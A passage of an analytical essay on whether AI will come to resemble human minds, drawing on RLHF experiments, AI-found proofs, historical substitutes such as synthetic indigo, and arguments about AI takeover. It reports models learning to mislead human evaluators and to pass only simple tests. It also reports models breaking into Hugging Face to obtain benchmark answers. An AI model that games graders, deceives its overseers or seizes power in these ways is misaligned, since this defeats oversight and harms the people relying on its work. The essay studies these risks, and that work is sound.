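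Training raised people's approval rate by 6 or 9 percentage points for the question-answering model's answers, depending on the reward model, and by 14 points for the programs, but the answers and programs were barely more correct. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose from 41% to 65% with one reward model and from 47% to 70% with the other. With the first reward model, evaluators picked the wrong option 58.5% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

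The question-answering model had learned to select or invent evidence for wrong answers. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read and made fewer of the mistakes people usually look for. Wen and colleagues also tried a detection method that had worked almost perfectly on a model deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did no better than chance on these models, which nobody had trained to deceive.

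The evaluators had three minutes for each question about a passage of some 5,000 tokens, which would take about 15 minutes to read in full. They would surely have caught more errors with more time, but that would also have cost more, since $1 buys a developer about three minutes of an evaluator's time.

The programming experiment also shows that a weak automatic checker can fail in much the same way as a hurried person. Wen and colleagues did not have enough human judgements to train a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests for each problem. They chose this reward because their evaluators typically wrote two or three simple tests. The full set averaged 34 tests per problem, and the model learned to pass the simplest ones without solving more problems.

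### When experts are wrong or disagree

Experts with plenty of time also make mistakes. Chandra and colleagues gave their 50 problems to several AI agents. A typical problem would take a specialist about a day or less. GPT-6 Astra, with access to the web, solved 49 at an average cost of $2.33.

The organisers initially thought that Astra had got several more wrong. When they and the experts checked again, they found subtle errors in the experts' solutions, and Astra was right every time. A developer who had used the original solutions as the answer key in training would have penalised the model for correct answers. The experts could still settle the matter because a calculation has a correct answer and they could find their mistakes once they knew where to look.

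Chandra and colleagues found the agents less impressive outside such calculations. In their experience, agents are poor at switching to an easier but equally interesting problem when the first is too hard. When asked to suggest new problems, the agents focus on details that a physicist might find dull. The physicists could not measure these weaknesses and acknowledged that others might have a different impression.

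Baig and colleagues tried to measure something similar in AI safety research. In August 2026 they asked models which of two research proposals experienced researchers had preferred. The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the researchers 60% of the time, which is barely distinguishable from chance on 92 comparisons. The other models did no better than chance. Other researchers would have made the same choices an estimated 77% of the time. When Sarah Wang reran the test in November, newer models scored near chance or below it.

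The human standard is less firm than the 77% makes it look. Before discussing the proposals, the researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time, little better than chance. Agreement rose to 68% for judgements they had discussed and felt strongly confident about. Baig and colleagues then kept only pairs with a large difference in score. Nobody carried out the proposed research to see which choice was better, so a model's low score might reflect poor judgement or just different preferences.

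The models were more clearly wrong to give too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, because they had been instructed not to. When the researchers removed that question, accuracy improved by 17 percentage points on the 18 pairs where both proposals had answered the same question. An AI rater may therefore favour an answer that fits the request over one that is more useful.

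### What checkers miss

A checker can reward only what its tests measure. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face to get the answers to a benchmark. A program that checked only their final answers would have given them full marks. A developer can add a test for that kind of cheating after discovering it, but a capable model may find another kind before the developer does.

Other goals are hard to test. No program can check whether advice was good for the person who received it, or whether a line of research was worth pursuing. As a result, AI can help more with some parts of alignment research than with others. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents develop training methods to reduce ten failures that public benchmarks can measure, such as deception and sycophancy. The best methods reduced the failures significantly, and still worked on a separate benchmark and on larger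 models. But choosing which failures to work on is closer to the judgement that TASTE measures, and the models do badly on TASTE.

Paul Christiano fears that the same weakness could lead to disaster. He is concerned that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading. At the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, he said he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", Forbes Australia reported.

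The experiments support the first part of this argument better than the last. The models that Wen and colleagues trained learned to score well without helping, but a takeover would require more than misleading answers. A model would also have to pursue high scores outside training, or acquire some other goal that human control would obstruct. Christiano's estimate of three years is a personal forecast, but it carries some weight because he helped develop training from human feedback and knows its limitations well.

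### A proof that people had overlooked

Mathematics has the best automatic checkers of any subject. If someone writes a proof in Lean, a program can confirm that every step follows from the definitions and axioms. A person still has to check that the formal statement means what mathematicians intended, but the statement is usually far shorter than the proof. The checker doesn't show why the result is true or whether it matters.

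Erdős problem 1196 is about primitive sets, which are sets of whole numbers in which no number divides another. For example, {4, 6, 9} is primitive, but {2, 6, 9} is not, because 2 divides 6. The problem concerns the sum of 1/(a ln a) over every number a in the set. In 1966 Paul Erdős and two colleagues conjectured that if every number in the set is large, this sum cannot be much more than 1. Jared Lichtman had proved an upper limit of about 1.399. In 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro, working on its own, proved that the upper limit approaches 1.

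*Primitive sets and von Mangoldt chains* (Alexeev, Barreto and colleagues, 2026) explains the idea with a random process that divides a number n by a randomly chosen factor. The factor must be a power of a prime, and each eligible power of the prime p has probability ln p / ln n. From 12, the process divides by 2 with probability 28%, by 4 with probability 28% and by 3 with probability 44%. The probabilities add up to 100% for every n because each number is a product of primes in exactly one way.

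Repeating this gives a chain of numbers in which each divides the one before, such as 12, 4, 2, 1. A chain can contain at most one member of a primitive set, because for any two numbers in a chain, one divides the other. A version of the process that runs upwards from 1 reaches a large number a with probability very close to 1/(a ln a). The probabilities of reaching the members of a primitive set can't add up to more than 1, so the sum in the conjecture can't be much more than 1 either.

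The AI's approach surprised Lichtman, who had worked on the problem for years. Since Erdős's first paper on the subject in 1935, mathematicians had begun by turning the problem from analysis into probability. This step felt so natural that nobody noticed a direct method that avoided it. The AI kept to analysis and used the von Mangoldt function, the source of the ln p in the process above. The function is famous, but its definition looks odd and unmotivated to students. Lichtman compared the proof to a chess opening that players had overlooked out of taste and habit.

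The proof's approach was unlike human work, but people could understand it. Alexeev and colleagues, who include Lichtman and Terence Tao, rewrote the proof in the language of probability, which the AI had not used. With further help from AI, they used the method to settle another 1966 conjecture and to give a shorter proof of the result that had taken Lichtman four years of his doctorate.

### Simplifying a proof for its readers

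The second example concerns two problems in computer science. One, called 3SUM, is to determine whether any three numbers in a list of n add up to zero, and the textbook method takes about n² steps. The other is to find the shortest route between every pair of points in a network, which takes about n³ steps for n points. Researchers had failed for decades to lower either exponent, and many believed it was impossible.

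*Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) reduces the exponents to 1.9992 for 3SUM and 2.9995 for APSP. Claude discovered the algorithm and later checked the paper's main results in Lean. Alman and Vassilevska Williams worked to understand the algorithm, then simplified, strengthened and extended it and made the presentation accessible.

The algorithm multiplies two large tables of numbers when only some entries of the result matter. It starts from a method that Don Coppersmith published in 1982 and leaves out the operations that contribute only to unwanted entries. This idea was less alien than the proof of problem 1196. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried similar approaches, but with other methods that lacked the necessary structure.

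The paper includes help for readers that a proof checker would not need. It works through one choice of settings in full before giving the general formula, and it has illustrations and an overview of the technique. In the same month, *A simplified proof of polynomial improvements for 3SUM and APSP* (2026) gave readers another version of the proof.

This effort was worthwhile because the result has almost no use beyond what researchers can learn from it. For a list of a million numbers, lowering the exponent from 2 to 1.9992 saves about 1% of the steps, and the more complicated algorithm would probably lose more than that in overhead. But researchers can now see why their assumption was wrong and apply the idea elsewhere, which they could not have done with only a certificate that the proof was correct.

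### Who pays for checking and explanation

In both cases, AI did the discovery and the formal checking, and people did much of the explaining. OpenAI's Codex and a tool from the company Math Inc. produced the Lean versions of the work on primitive sets, while the human authors wrote and reviewed the final proofs. A university chair, a research fund with private donors and the US National Science Foundation supported Tao's part of that work. Alman works at Columbia University and Vassilevska Williams at MIT. Universities and research funders therefore bear much of the cost of making AI mathematics understandable, while AI companies share the benefit through publicity. AI could take over some of the explaining too, since ChatGPT proofread the paper on primitive sets and suggested several of its remarks.

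Businesses have less reason to pay for understanding. Catalini and colleagues argue that the cost of automating work is falling quickly, while the cost of verifying it is falling slowly because checking takes human time. They expect companies to deploy more and more unchecked work, since each company gains from doing so and others bear part of the risk. They also warn that using AI to check AI gives false confidence if both have the same blind spots.

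Suppose an agent makes one error in 50 physics calculations, as Astra did, and an expert charges $200 to check each one. Checking all 50 to find the error costs $10,000, while running them costs less than $120. A company would pay for the checks only if an error would cost it more than $10,000. If the agent improves to one error in 500, the threshold rises to $100,000. Companies will therefore check less as models improve, and the errors that remain will be more likely to reach the public.

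Mathematics is a partial exception to this theory, because proof checkers have made even very long arguments easy to verify. The same could happen in other fields where people can state precisely what they want. Elsewhere, verification will still need experts, and AI may reduce their number by doing the work they used to train on. Catalini and colleagues call this the "Missing Junior Loop". It may already have begun in physics. Chandra and colleagues write that some of their problems would until recently have made good first projects for young researchers, but that supervisors should now assign them only as exercises.

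## What decided how far each substitute resembled the original

Tests mostly determined which properties of the original the makers of a substitute kept and which they dropped. Buyers paid for indigo according to how much of one molecule it contained, so BASF copied that molecule. DeepSeek's checkers tested R1-Zero's answers but not the content of its reasoning, and the reasoning became hard to read.

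The table compares the seven cases. "Nature's constraints" are the limits under which the original developed, such as a plant's chemistry or a brain's energy supply.

| Case | What people tested for | Likeness kept | Did the maker face nature's constraints? | Did a departure work better? | Who paid for likeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indigo | Share of the blue molecule; price | Mechanism in dyeing, and so output and behaviour | No; factories had coal tar, heat and catalysts | Later, for durability; jeans still need indigo | Hardly anyone; the exact copy was cheaper |
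| Rubber | Wear and price in car tyres; heat in heavy tyres | Behaviour under light loads | No, but chemists could not control the chain until 1955 | Yes in car treads, no in aircraft tyres | Buyers of truck and aircraft tyres |
| Insulin | Blood sugar; hypoglycaemia; safety | Action at the receptor; closer timing in the blood | No; the drug enters through the skin | Yes, modestly | Patients, insurers and health services |
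| Go, chess, vision and reading | Wins, correct labels, accurate predictions | Output, and part of the behaviour | No; programs can train on far more games or text | Yes for winning, no for predicting people | Chess players and researchers |
| Training on human text | Match with the text | Output, and behaviour over a wide range | No; a model has no body and reads far more | Yes on test scores, after reinforcement learning | Developers, while human text is a cheap source of ability |
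| Written reasoning | Correct answers; sometimes readability | Human words, with a partial link to mechanism | Partly; models also need notes for long problems | Mixed; latent steps were shorter but worse at mathematics | Developers, and customers who pay for the words |
| Human feedback | Raters' approval; later, automatic tests | Approved output, or only a correct result | No; an AI rater costs less than a cent per comparison | Yes where a program can check the answer | Developers who hire experts; universities |

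### Testing the rule

The table suggests that a substitute keeps resembling the original at the level where buyers or users check for resemblance or a law requires it. The table's seven rows are weak evidence for this, because in hindsight we can nearly always find someone who wanted whatever feature survived. Cases where the checks or requirements changed and little else did are better evidence.

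In each of these four cases, the resemblance was closer when training or regulation favoured it. DeepSeek's small model kept its reasoning in one language only when training rewarded that. Fel and colleagues' vision networks became more human-like when training penalised differences from people. Maia predicts human chess moves better than Leela, which has the same kind of network but did not train on them. The British navy switched to synthetic indigo once the government stopped requiring the natural dye, though the navy also had to consider price.

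R1-Zero mostly kept to human languages without being rewarded for it, because it had already learned them in pretraining. It therefore fits the rule less well than it first appears to.

Human insulin is a similar exception. It gives the same result as pig insulin on a blood sugar test, but once bacteria could make insulin, the human sequence was an obvious choice because it was already known to work. A substitute can therefore resemble the original even when nobody checks for resemblance, if the easiest design happens to be similar. That resemblance is secure only while the design keeps its advantage, and human insulin lost most of the market in rich countries once companies had an altered version to sell.

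In the reading studies, larger models match human text better, as pretraining requires, but are worse at predicting where a reader will slow down. Pretraining checked only the first kind of likeness, and the second declined even though the two are closely related.

Google's accidental penalty resembles the indigo buyers' test least, because it made a model mention shortcuts less in its reasoning without making it take fewer. Measuring the indigotin in a cake of dye doesn't change the cake, but training on a measurement changes the model, and may change only the part that was measured. The buyers' test is therefore comparable to reading a model's reasoning but not to training on it.

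A law can also require a substitute to be different. Kayser-Bril's *What artificial butter tells us about Artificial Intelligence* describes an early twentieth-century product that was hard to tell from butter. Almost everyone would have preferred butter, but the substitute was cheaper. Governments banned the name "artificial butter", so makers had to call it margarine, and France practically forbade its sale from 1897. A rule that chatbots must identify themselves as machines would likewise make them easier to tell from humans.

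The rule needs two changes to cover these cases. Makers preserve any property that somebody checks if faking it costs more than keeping it. They also keep unchecked similarities to the original until they find a cheaper or better design without them.

### Machines compared with animals

Engineers and evolution have often worked on the same problem, so there are many more comparisons to draw on. Flight is the best known. AI Impacts' *How energy efficient are human-engineered flight designs relative to natural ones?* (2020) compared two animals with nine machines by the distance each covers per unit of energy, and by that distance multiplied by the flyer's mass. On the second measure, a heavier flyer scores higher for covering the same distance with the same energy. The table gives the average estimates for four of these flyers.

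| Flyer | Distance per energy (metres per kilojoule) | Mass × distance per energy (kilogram-metres per joule) |
|---|---|---|
| Monarch butterfly | 350,000 | 0.21 |
| Wandering albatross | 240 | 2.2 |
| Spirit of Butts' Farm, a model aeroplane | 32 | 0.12 |
| Boeing 747-400 | 0.0021 | 0.61 |

On distance alone, the butterfly beats the 747 by a factor of more than 100 million, mostly because it weighs about half a gram and the aircraft weighs about 300 tonnes. When mass is taken into account, the 747 is nearly three times as good as the butterfly, but the albatross still beats the 747 by a factor of two to eight, depending on the estimates used.

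UBC's *A Simple Approach to the Energy Cost of Flying* provides an easy way to check the figure for the 747, using only the aircraft's glide slope and the efficiency of its engines. An airliner can glide about 18 metres forward for every metre it drops, so the drag on it is about one-eighteenth of its weight. Moving one kilogram forward by a metre therefore takes about 0.54 joules of work. The engines turn about 35% of the fuel's energy into that work, so the fuel supplies about 1.6 joules. This gives 0.64 kilogram-metres per joule, close to the estimate in the table.

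The albatross's lead is less certain. AI Impacts has marked the 2020 page as out of date and replaced it with a newer version. It called the original comparison weak evidence because the sample was small and none of the flyers was built purely for either measure. The comparison also left out the energy that birds take from the wind, and counting it would favour the albatross. The Max Planck Institute of Animal Behavior's *An updated estimation of cost of transport for flying species* reports that wind can greatly reduce the energy birds spend on flying.

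The evidence favors birds less when only gliding is compared. Harvey and Inman (2021), in *Aerodynamic efficiency of gliding birds vs comparable UAVs*, reviewed published measurements of birds and of drones weighing less than 20 kilograms to compare how far each can glide for a given loss of height, without help from the wind. They had expected the birds to be more efficient, but found no definitive evidence that any species was more or less efficient than a comparable drone, partly because different ways of measuring a bird's efficiency give conflicting results.

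Elsewhere engineers seem to be further behind. A dialysis machine uses two to three kilowatts for perhaps ten hours a week, or about 170 watts on average. A pair of kidneys may use half a watt, so the machine needs roughly 300 times as much energy. By similarly rough estimates, artificial hearts use 10 to 100 times as much energy as real ones, and Nvidia's V100 chip did a tenth to a hundredth as much computing per watt as a brain. Solar panels are an exception, since they capture sunlight at least as efficiently as leaves. But a panel may take 10,000 times as long as a fast-growing water plant to capture as much energy as went into making it.

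Forecasters have used such figures to predict AI progress. *Biological Anchors* describes how Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast for the foundation Open Philanthropy started from an estimate that the brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second. After comparing evolved systems with designed ones, and the abilities of existing AI with those of animals, Cotra assumed that AI would need ten times as many operations as the brain. This kind of adjustment works only if the gap between engineering and nature is similar across fields. That is doubtful, because the gap for the solar panel varies by a factor of more than 10,000 depending on the measure.

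People buy these machines despite their inefficiency, and that matters more for the question of likeness. Dialysis at 170 watts uses about 1,500 kilowatt-hours a year, which costs about $220 at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour. A kidney has to share the body's roughly 80 watts with every other organ, but the machine draws its power from a wall outlet, so it can clean blood in a completely different way.

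Kokotajlo, in *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI*, applies the same reasoning to minds. A brain ten times larger would need ten times the energy and would not fit through the birth canal, and a childhood ten times longer would give predators more time to kill the child. Evolution therefore had to produce intricate, efficient designs where an engineer might use a simple, inefficient one. Aeroplanes first flew at about the time engines matched the power-to-weight ratio of bird muscle, and they didn't need to flap, soar or use energy as efficiently as birds do.

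Kokotajlo was arguing about how soon powerful AI might arrive, but his reasoning is also relevant to whether AI will work like the brain. If the brain's design is largely a result of limits that a data centre doesn't have, AI developers have little reason to copy it. They face other limits, such as the price of computing and the supply of memory chips, which will lead them to different designs.

### Automation without thought

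Much past automation took over human work without resembling human thought at all, so AI may also do this. Someone toasting bread over a fire judges its colour and moves it, while a toaster holds the bread at a fixed distance from a steady heat source for a fixed time. A person cleaning an oven identifies different kinds of dirt and plans how to remove them, while a self-cleaning oven just gets very hot. Someone carving a chocolate rabbit has to know what a rabbit looks like, but when a mould is used, that knowledge is built into the mould's shape.

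People use thought for such jobs because it is already available and suits almost any task. A special tool costs more at first and does only one thing, but it is cheaper overall than thought once the task has come up often enough.

One fair objection is that a toaster removes the need for the thinking involved in making toast, rather than automating it. A machine that automated the thinking would have to watch the bread and decide when to turn it. This distinction makes the example more relevant to AI, because a company that wants toast has no reason to care which of the two machines it buys. Another objection is that somebody still had to think to design the mould, which is true, but they had to do so only once.

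The shift from human raters to automatic checkers follows the same pattern. A person judging a program reads it and considers what it is for, while a test suite runs it and compares its output with a list of expected results. Test suites have taken over part of the human judge's job without anything we would call intelligence.

A toaster can be a fixed tool because toast is always much the same. Work that changes from day to day, such as running a company or caring for a patient, needs something flexible, which is why language models are valuable. The argument therefore supports the prediction that fixed tools will take over the routine parts of a job, but it is much weaker evidence about whether the system that handles the rest will think like a person.

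### Reasons to build human-like AI

Some incentives favour substitutes that resemble the original. In *The Turing Trap*, the economist Erik Brynjolfsson (2022) argues that technologists, businesses and governments all have too much reason to build machines that match people. He worries that workers who are easy to replace lose their bargaining power, and that wealth and political power then go to whoever owns the machines. He calls this a trap because people without power would have no way to change it.

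Technologists like to copy human abilities because a person's success proves that the task is possible and useful. Businesses can automate one task at a time without redesigning the rest of their work, and they can easily measure the result. Taxes add to the incentive. Brynjolfsson compares two companies that each make $1 billion in profit, one with a thousand employees and the other with none. The second may pay the same corporate tax, but it owes no payroll tax and has no workers to pay income tax. In 2021 the top US federal rate was 37% on income from work and 20% on long-term capital gains.

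These incentives mostly concern output. A machine that takes over one step in a process has to take the same inputs and produce the same outputs as the person it replaces. If it works alongside people, they also need to predict what it will do, which favours human-like behaviour. None of this requires the machine to work like a person internally. Brynjolfsson himself says that many of the most powerful systems are very different from people, and quotes a computer scientist who said a chess program was superior because it had not learned from humans.

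The incentive may also weaken over time. Brynjolfsson imagines Amazon's founder putting robot cashiers in existing bookshops, which would have saved a little money. Amazon instead changed how people buy books so that no cashier was needed. Companies that reorganise their work around AI in this way will no longer need a substitute that fits a job designed for a person.

Brynjolfsson proposes changing what developers test as a remedy. Haupt and Brynjolfsson (2025), in *Position*, point out that most evaluations test AI systems with no people involved. They recommend "centaur evaluations", in which a person and an AI solve a task together (unrelated to the Centaur model of human choices). The Stanford Digital Economy Lab says that evaluation by imitation favours systems that replace people over systems that help them. If the rule about checks is right, centaur evaluations could do more than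 ordinary benchmarks to make AI human-like. A model that reasoned in a way its human partner couldn't follow would probably score worse with a partner than alone, so developers would have a commercial reason to keep it understandable.

Many people also want something that can replace a person in conversation. Kayser-Bril cites surveys in which British teenagers turn to chatbots for psychological support and young Polish women rely on ChatGPT for gynaecological advice. He thinks they do so because professionals are too expensive, too far away or hard to trust. If so, these surveys are evidence of demand for cheap help, but little evidence of whether users want it to seem human. A companion chatbot is different, because human warmth is a large part of what it offers and the user has weeks or months to notice when it behaves oddly.

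Demand for companions is therefore a reason to preserve human-like behaviour, but users see only the model's words. In Jones and Bergen's Turing test, changing GPT-4.5's instructions roughly doubled how often people judged it to be the human. A company can evidently add a human manner with little effort, however the model works internally. A virtual colleague has to meet a higher standard than a companion because its co-workers depend on its work as well as its conversation, but they can't see how it works internally either.

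### Whether efficiency leads back to the brain

Jacob Cannell's *Brain Efficiency* makes the main economic argument that AI will work like a brain. Cannell argues that the brain is already close to the physical limits for a practical computer. If he is right, engineers seeking the cheapest intelligence will end up with something like a brain, "as constrained by physics". AI would then need an upbringing vaguely like a person's, and psychology would be more useful for AI safety than abstract mathematics.

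Cannell estimates that the brain runs on about 10 watts, while a graphics chip doing a similar amount of computing needs about 300. He thinks the greater difference lies in memory. The brain stores the strength of each connection at the connection. A chip has to fetch these values from separate memory, which he calculates would take about 300 kilowatts for a brain-sized network updated 100 times a second. An efficient machine would therefore have to store information where it uses it, as the brain does.

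*The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* disputes Cannell's physics. It starts from the Landauer limit, the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information, which is about 0.02 electronvolts at room temperature. Cannell estimated that an eight-bit multiplication takes about 6,000 electronvolts, because he assumed that the machine would represent numbers by varying amounts of charge, as the brain does. A digital multiplication could in principle use less than 0.32. Moving a bit requires no minimum energy. For example, a hard drive drifting through space uses none to carry its data. In the discussion afterwards, Cannell said that he meant the limits of conventional computers, and agreed that he should say so more carefully.

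In a public contest to examine Cannell's claims, one entrant calculated that a real 100-metre cable could carry data using about 0.05 femtojoules per bit per millimetre, roughly 1/200 of the 10 or so femtojoules Cannell had given as a lower bound. Steven Byrnes, who expects AI to become ruthless, was among the four winners. According to *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony*, the organiser began as a supporter of Cannell's view and ended "much more skeptical". He judged the entries as a layman, however, and still thought many of Cannell's points about design trade-offs were sensible.

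Cannell's point about memory may hold even if his physical limits don't, since moving data takes significant time and energy in today's chips. But the point concerns hardware, and a chip that stores information where it uses it could still run a program that plans or reasons in ways no person does. His article does not directly address how efficient the brain's learned methods are, and he has called his case on software "softer and less quantitative".

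A system can also resemble a brain without resembling a human. Cannell notes that primates, whales and elephants evolved large brains separately, and that the long-finned pilot whale has about 37 billion neurons in its neocortex, compared with about 20 billion in a human. If efficiency produced all of these brains, it allowed very different minds. Even if his argument succeeded, it would therefore support similarity in how the hardware is arranged much better than similarity in goals or ways of thinking.

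### Where the analogy with materials fails

BASF built the indigo molecule from unrelated materials, whereas language models learn from what people produce. In an interview that the programmer Simon Willison quotes, Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, says that evolution produced animals, but developers train models "by imitation of humans", and the result is more like a ghost. *speaking with ghosts* quotes an earlier post in which he calls these models "a kind of statistical distillation of humanity's documents".

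Synthetic indigo had to become cheap enough to justify making an exact copy. Language models already resemble people in many ways when pretraining ends, so the economic question is whether later savings will justify moving away from that resemblance. The history of materials therefore understates the importance of the starting point, which for R1-Zero explains why it kept to human languages.

A model trained on human text also picks up far more than anyone asked for, whereas chemists put into a dye only what they intend. It learns people's jokes, errors and moral views along with their knowledge, and developers have no complete list of what it has learned. Some of those traits may matter for safety even though no buyer tests for them. Under the revised rule, they would last only until training produced something that scored better, and their loss might go unnoticed.

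Insulin is the closest of the three materials to a language model, because its makers gave bacteria instructions for a molecule from the human body. But a laboratory can confirm that each batch of insulin has the right sequence, and there is not yet a similar test for human values in a model. *When Planes Fly Better than Birds* (Banerjee, 2025) raises a related doubt about the comparison with flight. An aeroplane can succeed without resembling a bird because people mainly want it to fly, and the laws of flight are well understood. People want AI to be comprehensible and fair as well as effective, and it is much harder to tell when a machine has met those standards.

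The examples are also a selected sample. People remember indigo and margarine because they sold. BASF's first synthetic indigo product failed after three years, and few people outside the field have heard of AspB10, the insulin that caused tumours in rats. The comparisons with living organs leave out most organs. Nobody understands the liver well enough to copy all its functions, and an artificial organ that used 100 times as much energy as the original would often be useless inside a body. AI Impacts chose its flyers informally, and Kokotajlo wanted a broader study to find out whether flight was typical.

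This selection favours things that are easy to specify and test. Preserving what matters looks easy in these cases because colour, wear and blood sugar all have good measures. The disagreements among AI safety researchers in *TASTE* showed that good judgement has no such measure.

Sales figures also miss whatever customers didn't notice. Synthetic indigo counts as a success by sales, even though its pollution affects people who had no say in choosing the dye.

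## Whether a safe AI has to be human-like

Cheaper methods may produce AI that thinks less like a person, and buyers may not notice the change. The danger would depend on whether people can safely rely on a system they cannot understand by comparing it with themselves.

### Benson-Tilsen's dilemma

In January 2023 the AI safety researcher Tsvi Benson-Tilsen argued that AI would cause trouble whether or not it was human-like. He considered the first AI able to do almost any task as well as a competent person. If it worked internally like a human, he argued, developers could quickly make it far more capable. If it didn't, they would struggle to make it try to do what people want. He acknowledged that real systems may fall somewhere in between.

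He uses "working like a human" to mean having most of the same sources of ability as a human, not getting angry or being slow at arithmetic. He calls these sources "dark matter" because nobody yet understands most of them.

A human-like mind running on computers would escape many of a brain's limits. If it gets new ideas by combining pairs of old ones, 100 ideas give it 4,950 pairs to try, and 1,000 ideas give it 499,500, about a hundred times as many. Developers could also copy one productive habit of thought into ten thousand minds, and a mind that does not age could learn from projects that last longer than a human life. Benson-Tilsen therefore expects such an AI to improve very fast.

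He bases his argument about AI that does not work like us on how people understand one another. When a colleague picks up a coffee cup, you can guess what she will do next because a cup means much the same to you. You understand her goals similarly, by using your own mind as a model of hers. An AI whose abilities come from different sources might have a goal you recognise but pursue it in ways you would never expect, because the rest of its mind is unfamiliar.

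Benson-Tilsen thinks you can rely on habits learned from watching the AI only while it keeps using its abilities in familiar ways, and that the patterns will break down as it takes on new kinds of problem. You have a better chance of understanding what a person does with a new problem, because you can apply the same abilities to it yourself.

He allows for some exceptions. Law, negotiation and proof may place much the same demands on any mind, so people might understand an alien AI's conduct in those areas. An AI might also be unlike us but easy to understand, or hard to understand but possible to align. Failing that, people might find a system that they cannot align in his sense but can use safely until the most dangerous period has passed.

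The proof of Erdős problem 1196 supports his exception for proofs, because people could check it and learn from it without knowing how the model arrived at it. But few of the decisions that people want to delegate can be checked as well.

The two sides of the dilemma are not equally strong. Benson-Tilsen expects AI to improve fast in any case, so speed is a weak reason to avoid making it human-like. But an AI is hard to understand by analogy only if it is unlike us. *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* therefore proposes making AI human-like on purpose. Nobody yet knows what code would produce human-like social and moral drives, but the paper argues that sufficiently similar drives in an AI could probably lead to a good future, since people's drives can.

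### The argument that alien drives end in catastrophe

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. *IABIED Book Review* quotes its central claim, that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like current techniques, "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die".

*How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (Carlsmith, 2025) breaks the argument into steps. Training leaves an AI with a mix of strange drives that happened to earn high scores. The world that would best satisfy those drives has almost no value to humans. A superintelligent AI could take over and create that world, so it would.

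The first step rests on how little developers know about what they are making. AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* compares training an AI to growing a plant, which takes water, soil and sunlight but doesn't require the grower to understand DNA. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Soares used the human taste for sweet and fatty food to show how the result can go wrong. That taste led our ancestors to eat healthily, but it led people to eat badly once they had invented fast food and Oreos. Similarly, an AI that is helpful today might have drives that make it helpful only until it has more options.

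Strange drives alone would not make an AI want to take over, but Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI with many complicated preferences will probably have at least one that is open-ended. The AI could then always satisfy that preference slightly better by using a little more matter and energy, and people would be in the way.

An older version of the argument, which did not mention alien drives, held that extreme optimisation for even slightly wrong values leads to a worthless world. A powerful AI would therefore need exactly the right values, and human-like values with one omission could be as disastrous as alien ones. If this is correct, making an AI's values similar to ours gives little protection unless the match is perfect.

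### Carlsmith's reply

Carlsmith, who was about to join Anthropic when he wrote the essay, is unsure that current methods produce alien motives. Pretraining gives a model concepts such as honesty and harmlessness early on, whereas evolution could not give our ancestors the direct goal of spreading their genes because they had no concept of genes. He notes that models have mostly misbehaved for reasons people can recognise, such as completing a task. Still, he finds it plausible that a full understanding of today's models would reveal very strange motives.

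Carlsmith mainly replies that strange motives need not be fatal. Yudkowsky distinguishes a "sovereign" AI, which people could trust to run the future without correction, from a "corrigible" one, which has imperfect values but doesn't resist correction or seize power. Carlsmith accepts that current methods are unfit for building a sovereign. He wants developers to build AI that follows instructions safely, which he thinks leaves much more room for error.

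Safety would then depend much more on whether the AI refuses dangerous options than on whether it shares our long-term goals. An honest person doesn't make a statement if she thinks it's a lie. She doesn't try to minimise the number of lies in the world, and she may refuse to lie today even if refusing will lead her to tell five lies later. An AI could treat instructions the same way, obeying an order to shut down even though it could obey no further orders afterwards.

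Carlsmith imagines two AIs to show why an AI with strange motives can still make such refusals. One cares about honesty, and the other cares about "schmonesty", an alien concept that gives the same verdicts throughout training but differs in some other cases. The second AI is dangerous only if the two concepts give different verdicts in a situation it meets, and the difference leads it to seize power. Two people also have slightly different ideas of honesty, and we don't conclude that one of them is a liar.

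Carlsmith's main comparison is with image classifiers. They can misclassify altered pictures that would fool no human, so they evidently do not see as we do, but they are reliable enough for many practical uses, including on pictures unlike those in their training data. Carlsmith thinks rejecting a forbidden action is more like recognising a cat than like producing the most catlike image possible. A slightly wrong concept of a cat may be good enough for recognition, but a search for the most catlike image would exploit the concept's errors.

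The comparison is helpful, but safety requires much higher reliability. An image classifier with 99.9% accuracy would be excellent. Suppose an AI handles a billion tasks a year, and one in a million offers it a chance to do serious harm. If it refuses each of those 1,000 chances with 99.9% probability, independently of the others, the probability of at least one harmful act in a year is 63%. The failures might not be independent, because copies of one model share the same concepts and could all go wrong in the same situation.

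Carlsmith concedes that standards must be far higher for an AI that might destroy the world, and that alien motives make it harder to predict what an AI will do in new situations. He sees these motives as a source of uncertainty, while Yudkowsky and Soares see them as close to a guarantee of disaster. He would limit the AI's opportunities to do harm as well as shape its motives, and he places most of his hope in AI of intermediate ability, which could help with alignment research. He calls reliance on alien motives in something smarter than people "extremely dangerous" and wants to move away from it quickly.

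Commercial demand makes his plan harder to carry out. Companies want agents that pursue results over months or years, and an agent forbidden to break the law will, other things being equal, make less money than one that is allowed to. A capable agent that is banned from lying may look for a way to take control without lying. Developers could give the ban more weight, but an AI that gave it absolute priority might be too cautious to be useful. An agent with human-like motives would face the same temptation, so alien motives don't cause the problem.

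### What Pachocki means by an alien mind

In his September 2026 essay *An Alien Mind*, Jakub Pachocki describes AI as "grown more than designed". Developers repeat a simple optimisation step with an enormous amount of computing power, and the result can simulate parts of human behaviour. Because this process is so different from the one that produced human intelligence, he thinks we can't assume that AI will follow human principles by default, or extend them to new situations as a person would.

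He distinguishes goal alignment, which means trying to do the assigned task, from value alignment, which means acting reasonably when instructions are unclear or the situation is unfamiliar. He considers value alignment more important in the long run and describes two ways of teaching it.

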